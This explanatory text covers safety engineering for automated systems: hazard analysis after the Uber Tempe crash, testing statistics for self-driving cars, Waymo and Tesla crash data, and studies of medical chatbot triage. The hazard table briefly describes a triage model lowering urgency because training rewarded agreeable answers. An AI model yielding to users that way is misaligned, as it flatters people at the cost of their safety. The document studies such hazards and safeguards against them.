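Uber expected the safety management system to take until 2024. Laing (2020) reported in *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture* that Uber also promised in August 2020 to publish more safety information. Another developer later acquired Uber's self-driving unit. The NTSB closed its recommendation to Uber in April 2024, according to the agency's page *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*. It had closed its recommendation to the state administrators' association in 2020.

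NHTSA declined to make the reports compulsory. In a letter to the NTSB, NHTSA (2020) argued that developers had not agreed on how to evaluate such information, and that voluntary disclosure was the best and quickest way to achieve transparency and safety. When the NTSB completed its investigation, 16 companies had submitted voluntary reports, while 62 held permits to test in California. An NTSB investigator said that some of the reports "read like marketing brochures", according to The Truth About Cars' *Regulators, Mount Up* (2019). NHTSA's concern about evaluation was reasonable, because a regulator that cannot judge a report may approve it without knowing whether the testing is safe. But a regulator can ask why a company has disabled a car's emergency brakes without an agreed measure of driving skill.

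The NTSB's page *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems* listed both recommendations to NHTSA as open in April 2026, with the agency's response marked unacceptable. NHTSA has since moved towards different requirements. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the agency planned to define the driving abilities an automated vehicle must have and tests to measure them. A bill in Congress, the SELF DRIVE Act, would require manufacturers to prepare a safety case and make it available to regulators, according to the law firm Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*. In June, another law firm, Holland & Knight (2026), wrote that it was still unclear whether the responsible House committee would agree on broad legislation for automated vehicles.

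The NTSB was still awaiting a response from Arizona in April 2026. To test there with a safety driver, a company affirms on an Arizona Department of Transportation form that its vehicles comply with the law and that only trained, authorised people will operate them. ABC15 (2025) reported that Tesla submitted its self-certification on 19 September 2025 and received approval within days.

Prosecutors charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. Newsday (2023) reported that Vasquez pleaded guilty in July 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Prosecutors had decided in 2019 not to charge Uber.

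### How to analyse hazards

A hazard analysis need not be elaborate. Most methods include these five steps:

1. **Define the operating domain.** Uber limited its tests by route, speed and weather, but not by darkness. The definition should also cover how people behave there. In Tempe, a brick pattern on the central median looked like a footpath leading to the place where Herzberg crossed, despite signs telling pedestrians to use the crosswalk.
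2. **List the hazards.** The team should draw on accident records, similar products and people who know the setting, such as Uber's operators. Each entry should name a state of the system and the conditions that make it dangerous, for example "the car treats a moving person as stationary, and that person is about to enter its lane".
3. **Rate severity and likelihood.** Severity is how bad the harm could be. Likelihood should reflect the whole fleet or user base. If software mishandles one trip in 10,000, a fleet that makes 50,000 trips will meet the problem about five times.
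4. **Assign a safeguard to each serious hazard, and a person responsible for it.** Removing the hazard through design is best. Automatic protection comes next, and warnings and instructions last, because they depend on someone noticing and obeying them.
5. **Check that the safeguards do not share a cause of failure.** If two safeguards each fail once in 100 emergencies and their failures are independent, both will fail together once in 10,000. If both depend on the same distracted person, they may fail together once in 100.

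The team then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable for a public test. It has to repeat the analysis when the system, its surroundings or a safeguard changes. Uber should have done this before it removed the second operator.

### What the standards ask

Four engineering standards turn these steps into detailed requirements. Two are specific to road vehicles, one covers autonomous products and one covers medical devices.

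ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, such as a brake controller that stops sending commands. Engineers rate each hazardous event by how severe the injuries could be, how often the vehicle is in the relevant situation, and how easily the driver or others could avoid harm. The combined rating determines how rigorous the development and testing must be. Applying the standard would have missed much of what went wrong in Tempe, because the main problems there were not malfunctions.

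ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but its design or sensors are not good enough for the situation. It also covers misuse the maker could reasonably foresee. Engineers look for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, such as a person pushing a bicycle across a dark road, and run tests to find conditions they had not thought of. The full standard appeared in 2022, four years after the crash.

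UL 4600 calls for the maker of an autonomous product to produce a safety case. It lists many topics and potential hazards that the maker must address or explain leaving out, but it does not set a pass mark for driving performance. Before the standard was published, the NTSB observed that it focused on finished vehicles and would not give comprehensive guidance for testing unfinished ones. SAE International, an engineering society, had already issued guidelines for that stage in 2015, which covered training and supervising test operators and moving gradually to more complex roads.

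ISO 14971 sets out a risk management process for medical devices, including software. The maker describes the intended use and foreseeable misuse, identifies hazards, and estimates the probability and severity of harm. It judges the results against criteria for acceptable risk, applies safeguards in the order given in step 4, and checks whether the safeguards have created new risks. If it cannot estimate a probability, it must still list the possible consequences. The maker continues this process after the product is on sale.

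Developers can combine any of these standards with different methods of finding hazards. In failure modes and effects analysis, a common method, engineers work out how each component could fail and what would happen next. This would be good for finding the consequences of a broken lidar unit. Engineers use system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to look for dangerous interactions that can occur even when every component works.

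An STPA team begins with the losses it wants to prevent, such as a death. It draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, including human operators and managers. For each command, it asks whether harm could result if the command is missing, wrong for the situation, badly timed, or too short or long. Finally, it looks for possible causes of each harmful case.

If the team in Tempe had used STPA, it would have asked when a late braking command could kill someone. This could happen when the software waits for an operator who is looking elsewhere and has had no alert. The diagram would also have included the supervisors, who had video of the operators but rarely reviewed it. STPA takes time and skill. It also does not produce probabilities, so a team needs other evidence to decide how much risk remains.

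### Example: a triage assistant

Suppose a health insurer wants to turn a general-purpose chatbot into a triage assistant, which tells people how urgently they need care. The team first narrows the operating domain to adults in the US who write in English about their own new physical symptoms, excluding pregnant users. The assistant gives one of four answers: call an ambulance, see a clinician today, book an appointment or care for yourself at home. It does not name a diagnosis or recommend a dose.

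The worst loss is a death or lasting injury because someone sought care too late. Needless emergency visits are another loss, since they cost patients money and fill hospitals. Five entries from the team's list might look like this, with illustrative ratings from before any safeguards:

| Hazard | Possible cause | Severity and likelihood | Safeguard | Weakness to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant tells someone having a heart attack to rest at home | The person mentions only nausea and jaw pain, and the model settles on a common, harmless explanation | Death; occasional | Fixed questions about warning signs, with a rule outside the model that sends serious answers to emergency care | A person who describes symptoms vaguely may answer the questions vaguely too |
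| Someone in an emergency keeps typing when they should call for help | The assistant asks one follow-up question after another | Death; occasional | Emergency signs come first, the emergency number stays on screen, and the software limits the number of questions | A very ill person may not read the screen |
| The assistant applies adult advice to a baby with a fever | A parent uses their own account | Death; likely without an age check | The software asks who is ill and how old they are, and passes children to a nurse | The parent may enter their own age |
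| The assistant treats a head injury as minor although the person takes a blood thinner | The person mentioned the drug early in a long conversation, and the software dropped that message | Death; rare | The software stores medicines separately and includes them with every request to the model | The model may fail to extract the drug's name in the first place |
| The assistant lowers the urgency because the user objects | The model's training rewarded agreeable answers | Serious injury; occasional | The urgency can rise during a conversation, but only a nurse can lower it | The user may start a new conversation |

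The blood thinner entry resembles the Tempe crash, where the software discarded earlier positions it needed. An analysis of component failures might miss this hazard, because the model could give a sensible answer to the messages it received.

The team can use rough numbers to judge the first hazard. Suppose the assistant handles a million conversations a year, and in one of every 1,000 the user is having a heart attack. If the model gives falsely reassuring advice to 5 percent of those 1,000 users, that is 50 people. Fixed questions that catch 80 percent of these errors would reduce the number to 10. But if the users who get the wrong advice also tend to give vague answers, the questions might catch only 20 percent of the errors, which leaves 40. The team therefore has to test the questions on the cases that the model gets wrong.

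Using a second copy of the model to check the first has a similar weakness, because both copies may have learned the same mistake. A simple rule or a nurse is less likely to fail in the same cases as the model. But two of the safeguards in the table rely on nurses, so the team has to decide what happens when none is available. The assistant could direct users to urgent care instead, although some would go unnecessarily. The rule about warning signs would also send people there unnecessarily if it were too broad.

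### Can anyone list every hazard?

A common objection is that hazard analysis suits machines with a few well-understood functions, while open-ended systems such as chatbots have too many hazards to list. Uber's engineers had only a few object classes to consider and still overlooked people crossing mid-block. Developers who favour learning from use can add that some hazards appear only in the real world, and NHTSA's letter referred to guidance that treats road testing as necessary for development.

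The usual reply is that limits on use keep the list finite. The triage team has to list the ways four possible answers could harm an adult with new symptoms, not every sentence a user might type, because many different sentences lead to the same hazard. The software has to enforce the limits, since a sentence in the terms of use would not stop a parent from asking about a baby. If the team still cannot produce a manageable list, it should narrow the use further.

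If the assistant turns a parent away at two in the morning, the parent may ask an ordinary chatbot that has none of these safeguards. This is a good reason to build and test a version for children, perhaps starting with one age group and having a nurse review each answer. Uber similarly returned to the road at lower speed on a much shorter route.

Limits also make the list of hazards manageable, but not complete. Some users will give a false age or describe someone else's symptoms as their own, and the team will miss other hazards entirely. Real-world testing can find some of these, but the NTSB told the Department of Transportation in 2018 that a developer should define what "safe" means before pilot tests on public roads. For the triage assistant, this means agreeing before the trial which errors would stop it and who has the authority to stop it.

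## Working out how much testing is enough

A team that has built a triage assistant and agreed which errors would stop a trial still has to decide how many cases the assistant must get right before the public can use it. The rarer the worst errors need to be, the larger that number is, and for very rare errors it can be more than anyone could test.

Average accuracy is a poor measure of these errors because emergencies make up a small share of use. If one conversation in 1,000 concerns an emergency, an assistant could miss every emergency and still give the right advice 99.9 percent of the time.

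### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a system fails in a proportion p of trials, and the trials are independent, so that one result does not affect another. The system passes one trial with probability 1 − p, and n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below p, the team needs so many trials that a system with a failure rate of p would have at most a 5 percent chance of passing them all:

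(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). Because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the team needs about 3/p trials without a failure.

The rule also works in reverse, so n trials without a failure show that the failure rate is below about 3/n. A thousand trials without a failure rule out a failure rate above about 3 in 1,000, but not a rate of 1 in 1,000.

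### Miles without a death

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study for the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars, treating each mile as a trial. US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate shows that the cars would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars 12.5 years if they drove day and night at 25 miles per hour.

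That is the easiest version of the test, because it assumes that nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the miles needed to measure a failure rate, or to show that it is 20 percent lower than the human rate:

| What the test has to show, with 95 percent confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
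| Actual rate, to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20 percent lower than for human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row assumes that the cars really are 20 percent better and that the test has an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" and also need simulations, tests of particular scenarios and pilot studies.

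Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, suggested counting crashes instead of deaths, because seat belts and airbags will still prevent most crashes from becoming fatal. About a million miles would then be enough. This method is practical, but it assumes that a driverless car's crashes are no deadlier than a human driver's. A car that never had minor collisions but sometimes failed to brake for a person pushing a bicycle would still have a low crash count.

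### Testing the triage assistant

For the triage assistant, each trial is an emergency, and the assistant fails if it does not send the user to urgent care. By the exact formula, it must handle 299 emergencies without a miss to show that its miss rate is below 1 percent. Ordinary conversations do not count. A random sample of live use would need about 299,000 conversations to include that many emergencies, so the team would probably write its cases or adapt them from medical records.

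A test that allows no misses will often fail a good assistant. An assistant with a true miss rate of 0.1 percent, a tenth of the limit, would fail about 26 percent of the time. If the team allows one miss, it needs 473 emergencies, and the same assistant would fail only about 8 percent of the time. The team has to choose between these tests before it starts. If it plans for 299 cases, sees one miss and then extends the test to 473, an assistant with a 1 percent miss rate has a 7.6 percent chance of passing instead of 5 percent.

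A miss rate of 1 percent can harm many people when an assistant is widely used. With a million conversations a day and one emergency in every 1,000, the assistant would miss 10 emergencies a day, or 3,650 a year. If one conversation in 100 were an emergency, it would miss 100 a day. To show that it would miss no more than one a year, even at the rate of one emergency per 1,000 conversations, the team would need about 1.1 million test emergencies without a miss. Some of the people whose emergencies it missed would have stayed at home even without the assistant, so the team should also find out what its users would otherwise do.

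### How the assumptions break

These calculations assume that test cases resemble real use. A written case usually lists the important symptoms clearly, while a frightened person may leave them out, so researchers also test chatbots with real users. The mix of cases also matters. If only 20 of the 299 emergencies are strokes, a test with no misses shows only that the miss rate for strokes is below about 14 percent.

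The cases also have to be independent. If the team writes 30 stories and rewords each about ten times, the results may provide little more evidence than 30 cases, which would rule out only a miss rate above about 10 percent.

Safety evidence applies only to the version tested, so strictly speaking the count returns to zero after each change unless the developer can show that the change does not affect the result. The triage team can rerun 299 cases overnight, whereas a car company cannot repeat 275 million miles after every update. The triage team will need new cases, however, if its developers have been adjusting the assistant to pass the old ones.

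Finally, software can fail for many users at once. Every car with the same software has the same faults, whereas human drivers make their mistakes separately. Suppose a bad update makes the triage assistant miss every emergency for six hours. At 1,000 emergencies a day, it would miss 250, as many as it normally misses in 25 days. This would raise the year's total misses by only about 7 percent, so it would barely show in the annual average.

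### Why testing alone cannot show very high reliability

Two papers from 1993 set out the limits of testing for software that must almost never fail. Ricky Butler and George Finelli, of NASA, considered life-critical systems with targets as strict as one failure in a billion hours. Under the zero-failure rule, showing that a system meets that target would take three billion hours of testing, or about 340 years with 1,000 copies running continuously. A common suggestion was to run several separately written programs and use the majority's output. Butler and Finelli objected that this helps enough only if the programs fail independently, and that showing this would also take an impossible amount of testing.

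Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini asked how confident someone should be in a system after a long run without failure. If a system has run for t hours without failure and a person knows almost nothing else about it, the probability that it will run for another s hours without failure is t/(t + s). After 1,000 hours without failure, it has only an even chance of completing another 1,000. A claim of much higher reliability needs other strong evidence, such as a very simple design. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that such evidence could justify a claim of one failure in a billion hours.

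*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a safety engineering mailing list, applies similar reasoning to the RAND study. Its author, who worked on a later paper about the problem, objects that Kalra and Paddock considered only the miles a car had driven, although no developer would put a car on the road without first taking many precautions. Safe miles can add to the confidence those precautions justify. But the author accepts that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence after safe driving still depends heavily on confidence beforehand. A clean road record therefore cannot make up for a missing hazard analysis.

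### Waymo's crash data

Waymo has driven far enough to compare its injury crashes with those of human drivers. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It takes its own crash data from mandatory reports to NHTSA and counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. For human drivers, it uses police reports and mileage from the same areas, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the human figure for injury crashes, because about 32 percent of them are not reported to the police.

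On this basis, Waymo's cars had 95 percent fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death, and 82 percent fewer that caused any injury. The first figure comes from about three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, since a 95 percent confidence interval around three crashes extends only to about nine. Waymo's cars also had 93 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, but only 48 percent fewer rear-end crashes.

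Waymo's researchers published the method in a peer-reviewed journal article, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), which covered 56.7 million miles. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group, has since published its own comparison, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers removed incidents that a person would probably not report to the police, and found that Waymo had 68 percent fewer crashes than human drivers and 81 percent fewer injury crashes. The reduction in total crashes was 76 percent in Phoenix but only 35 percent in San Francisco, and a small sample in Austin showed 4 percent more crashes. These figures are less exact than they look because the researchers had to judge from short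 reports which crashes were serious enough to include.

There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on the streets where they operate, but it does not extend to every kind of driving. Waymo says it has too few miles to compare deaths separately, and its comparison does not cover freeways or snow. The human average includes drunk drivers and old cars, so a sober driver in a new car would be harder to beat. Waymo also combines the results from all its software versions, which could hide a recent decline in safety.

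Insurers want more information before they charge less for miles driven by automated vehicles. *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that an association of US insurers is asking for data on claims, causes and repair costs. Waymo cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, that found 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers overall.

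### Tesla's figures

Tesla has published much less about its robotaxis. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the company cited more than 380,000 miles without a human supervisor and "zero notable incidents". The 3/n rule shows only that the rate of notable incidents was below about 8 per million miles. If "notable" means someone was hurt, this is weak evidence. At the human rate in Waymo's data, 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, average drivers would have about a one in four chance of covering the same distance without an injury crash.

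*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, counts 24 driverless crashes in NHTSA's data over nearly 2 million miles to September, one of which put someone in hospital. Six happened in May and June, before Tesla's statement, which suggests that the company did not consider every crash notable.

Critics had claimed that these cars crashed about four times as often as human drivers during the period when most still carried safety monitors. Fortune (2026) reported 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles in Austin, or one every 57,000 miles, while Tesla's own figure for human drivers is one minor collision every 229,000 miles. The robotaxis look eight times worse when compared with police-reported crashes, but EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) notes that this comparison is unfair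 because people do not report most minor collisions. It estimates that human drivers crash about once every 200,000 miles when unreported collisions are included.

Even that comparison may be too harsh on Tesla. ArenaEV's *New data reveals how often Tesla's Robotaxis hit trouble* uses a similar raw count and gives Waymo one crash every 98,600 miles, twice EVXL's rate for human drivers. But when IIHS removed trivial incidents, it found that Waymo crashed far less often than people. Tesla's robotaxis might also look better after the same analysis, but IIHS could not do it for other companies because only Waymo regularly publishes its driverless mileage.

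Tesla publishes more about Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the driver assistance in its customers' cars, but a person watches the road in those cars, so the results are weak evidence of how safe robotaxis are. According to Electrek, Tesla reports one major collision every 5.3 million miles with the system and one every 660,000 miles for the average US driver. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Koopman called an earlier version of this comparison "marketing puffery", partly because the average US car is more than 12 years old. Tesla acknowledges that crashes are recorded differently in the two data sets, but calls the improvement "clear and undeniable" and considers a comparison with manually driven Teslas the most direct.

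The benefit is smaller when the comparison is with manually driven Teslas that have active safety features. Tesla's *Article 39*, which presents evidence for requests to regulators, reports 40 to 69 percent fewer major collisions with the system on, whereas the eightfold difference from the average driver would be a reduction of about 88 percent. Drivers also choose when to switch the system on, and they may do so in easier conditions.

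Crash counts can miss a hazard. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) records a petition alleging that Tesla robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The agency opened a review in October to decide whether to grant the petition. The document lists no crashes, but if the allegation is true, a child could be hurt before crash statistics show a problem.

### The cost of waiting

If road tests cannot settle the question before release, people will continue to die in ordinary cars while developers wait for certainty. In a 2017 study for RAND, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves compared allowing automated cars when they are 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 percent safer. According to RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*, the model covered 500 scenarios for how quickly the cars arrive, spread and improve.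 Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* reports that early release could prevent thousands of deaths over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30. Waiting did not save more lives in the long run in any scenario.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* quotes Kalra calling the wait for flawless cars a case of "the perfect being the enemy of the good". But the direct benefit of cars that are 10 percent safer is modest. If they did a tenth of the driving, they would save roughly 350 of the 35,000 or so lives lost on US roads each year. Most of the benefit in the model comes later, because cars that arrive sooner also spread and improve sooner.

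Nobody could tell from road deaths whether a car had met the 10 percent standard, because detecting a difference that small would take about 51 billion miles of driving by Kalra and Paddock's formula. A regulator using this standard might therefore approve a car that was worse than human drivers. Larger improvements are easier to confirm. Waymo's injury record now supports expansion on similar streets without the RAND model, but a company with little published data cannot make that argument.

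The model also counts total deaths without distinguishing who dies. A car that is safer on average may prevent a drunk driver's crash and cause another that kills a careful pedestrian. People near the first cars bear a risk they did not choose, while much of the benefit goes to others years later and the company earns the fares. But pedestrians never agreed to the risk from human drivers either, and Waymo's data suggest they are among those who gain most.

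The long-term benefit also depends on whether early versions improve. Waymo reported a 92 percent reduction in serious crashes at about 170 million miles and a 95 percent reduction at 271 million, so the reduction at least held up as the service grew. Motorhead counts about three driverless Tesla crashes a month from May to July, nine in August and six in September, and says that crashes rose faster than mileage. Those numbers are too small to establish a trend, but they are a reason not to assume that more driving makes a fleet safer.

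Delaying a health assistant has downsides too, but the triage team can reduce them by starting with a pilot instead of giving a million people a day an assistant that may miss 1 percent of emergencies. In a pilot with 10,000 conversations a month, about 10 would involve emergencies, and at a 1 percent miss rate the assistant would miss about one every 10 months. A nurse could read every conversation in time to call the person back, and the team could admit more users as the evidence grew.

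## Testing medical AI with real users

The triage assistant may handle 299 written emergencies without a miss and still fail with real users, who can also misread its answers or ignore good advice. AI developers tend to rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Benchmarks cost little to run, but medical systems that did well on stored questions or images have had problems in ordinary use.

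### People using a chatbot

Bean, Payne and colleagues tested 1,298 adults in the UK for *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, published in Nature Medicine in 2026. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one in which a student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

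The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally used at home, mostly web searches and their own knowledge. Participants then chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
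| Models alone, given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the people who used a chatbot, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

Information was lost in both directions between users and models. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73 percent of conversations, partly because users did not tell them enough. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important facts, and users supplied more symptoms later in only seven of those. The models also suggested about two possible conditions per conversation, of which a third were correct, and users were not good at picking the right one. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words,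 but one was correctly advised to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Scores on exam questions did not predict these results. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 questions from a medical licensing benchmark, all on conditions in the scenarios. In several cases a model scored above 80 percent on the questions while its users scored below 20 percent on the matching scenario. The researchers also tried a cheaper substitute for human testing, in which a second language model played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61 percent of the time, but their results for each scenario were unrelated to those of real people.

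The participants were acting, however. Someone with a real headache might describe it better than someone reading about one, or might be too frightened to type clearly. The study also covered only ten scenarios, mostly common conditions, and the researchers collected the data in autumn 2024 with models that are now old.

### What newer models change

OpenAI says it has since fixed some of the problems in the version of ChatGPT that Bean and colleagues tested, according to OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026). The researchers expected newer models to score higher on benchmarks but were unsure whether users would benefit.

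Newer models still make serious errors on written questions. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, published in November 2026, covers questions about breathing problems. Of 50 high-risk responses from each model, four from ChatGPT-5.5, eight from Gemini 3.5 Flash and eleven from Grok 4.1 advised less urgent care than the patient needed (under-triage).

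A larger study suggests that the design of the conversation matters as well as the model. In *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), Google randomly assigned 13,917 users of its Fitbit app to one of five chatbots. One answered whatever the user asked, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four kept asking about symptoms before giving a final list of possible diagnoses, and were 28 percent more accurate on average. Their questions address the problem of users who say too little.

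Google also had clinicians read some of the same conversations. The chatbots' lists of five possible diagnoses were right more often than the clinicians' lists, but the clinicians could not examine anyone or ask their own questions. The accuracy figures also cover only the 1,228 people who reported a diagnosis from a health professional. They leave out anyone who felt reassured and never saw a doctor, and a triage team would worry most about those people.

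The experiment shows that randomised testing, a common practice in the software industry, can work in medicine if participants consent and researchers measure something medical instead of engagement. User ratings transfer less well to medicine. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten laypeople and five physicians rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The physicians saw clear differences in accuracy and potential harm, while the laypeople liked all three about equally. The groups were very small, but developers that rely on thumbs-up ratings should take the result seriously.

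None of these studies tested whether people who use a current model choose the right level of care more often than people who do not.

### The test of ChatGPT Health

Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, published the first independent safety test of ChatGPT Health less than seven weeks after its launch (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*). They wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood tests. They ran each of the resulting 60 cases under 16 conditions, which varied the patient's race and sex, whether friends or family played down the symptoms, and whether something like a lack of insurance made it hard to get care.

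The test produced 960 responses. The prompt required the product to choose one of four levels of urgency: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Three physicians had decided the correct level for each vignette.

Among cases with a single correct answer, ChatGPT Health under-triaged emergencies in 52 percent of responses (33 of 64), telling these patients to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It also gave overly urgent advice in 65 percent of the mildest cases, although it never sent those patients to the emergency department.

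The study cannot show how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in general, because the 52 percent figure comes from 64 responses about only two conditions. The product under-triaged an asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, in five of 32. In a supplementary test on stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta, it did not under-triage in any of 128 responses. Combining the two sets would give a rate of 17 percent.

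It does show that the product repeatedly failed on one kind of asthma attack. In one explanation, the product described a raised carbon dioxide level as an early sign that the patient was not breathing well enough, but then played this down because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

The researchers also found a fault in one of ChatGPT Health's safeguards, a banner with the number of a suicide crisis line. For a patient who had thought about taking a lot of pills, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only symptoms, but in none when it also included normal lab results. The banner appeared for only four of the 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts. It appeared more reliably for a patient who had not thought of a method of suicide than for patients who had.

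An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to eWeek's *Would ChatGPT Health Recognize Your Medical Emergency?*, the company said it had designed the product for ongoing conversations in which users can add context. Ramaswamy and colleagues expected real users to get worse results because users give less complete information than a physician's vignette does. The UK study supports that expectation, while Google's experiment supports OpenAI's view that follow-up questions help. A test that uses a single written message cannot show which effect is larger.

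### The dispute over the answer format

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, asked how much of the failure came from the test itself. The Mount Sinai prompt required a single-letter answer, limited the model to the information in the message and did not allow it to ask questions.

The paper's first experiment tested five models on 17 new scenarios. On an asthma case, three of the models recommended emergency care in 0 to 24 percent of trials when they had to pick a multiple-choice letter, but in every trial when they could answer in their own words. The other two, both Claude models, were right every time in both formats. An early version of the paper concluded that natural conversation corrects the models' triage errors.

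The researchers withdrew that general claim after a second experiment, in which they gave six models the original 60 vignettes in four formats. A physician checked that the versions rewritten in a patient's style kept the same facts and urgency.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Acceptable answers, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 17% |
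| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient's style | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient's style | Letter | 84.4% | 21% |

This time, free text made the emergency results look worse. But every free-text answer counted as under-triage was one level too low, and these answers typically advised being seen the same day. For ketoacidosis without lab results, the models typically told patients to check their blood sugar and ketones at once, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they could not check. Two AI judges had to assign such answers to one of four levels, and often chose "24 to 48 hours". A physician who reviewed a small sample considered this advice safe and did not agree that the patient in the asthma case had to go to the emergency department.

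A developer should therefore be wary of any single under-triage percentage, including a low one. The reply does not show that ChatGPT Health triages safely, because the product was not available in the researchers' region and they tested other models. They also did not run the 16 variations of each vignette. ChatGPT Health had under-triaged one of the four emergency vignettes in their basic version. The reply did not test the crisis banner, so the finding about it stands. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) announces plans to test updated versions of ChatGPT Health.

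Both teams sent one message and scored one answer for each case. Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that 60 percent of free-text answers depended on something the patient still had to check or report. They propose conversations with scripted patient replies, so that a model's questions are answered before anyone scores its advice. Such conversations would be a good addition to the triage team's 299 cases, but they would not show whether patients follow the advice.

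### Psychiatric emergencies

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026), first released in April 2026, found far fewer missed emergencies. The researchers used 112 vignettes about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and eating disorders. An AI model wrote the vignettes, a psychiatrist checked them, and fifty clinicians independently rated how urgent they were. The chatbots underestimated the urgency in 23 of 415 responses to emergencies, or 5.5 percent. The rate was 8.1 percent when the researchers used the clinicians' ratings as the standard.

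Of the chatbots' wrong answers, 97 percent overstated the urgency. For cases that needed an assessment within a week, the chatbots were right only 20 percent of the time. Chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to exaggerate the urgency of other cases more. A developer can reduce missed emergencies this way, but more patients will then make needless visits. Asking the chatbots how sure they were would not have caught the 23 missed emergencies, because they reported high confidence in every case.

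The study's 95 percent confidence interval for missed emergencies is wide, from 1.8 to 15.9 percent, partly because there were only 28 different emergencies. Each message contained every relevant fact and was typically more than 550 words long, which few people in a crisis would write. The researchers tested the underlying models rather than the consumer products built on them. Two of the authors work for Microsoft, which sells a competing health assistant, and a third is a contractor there. The study suggests that current models can recognise most psychiatric emergencies when someone describes them fully, but it cannot show whether the models would get the same facts from a person who is confused or hiding them.

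### Google's eye screening in Thailand

Google had encountered the difference between stored data and real clinics years earlier. Its software screens photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) compared the software with human graders on 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme, all of them "gradable", or clear enough to assess.

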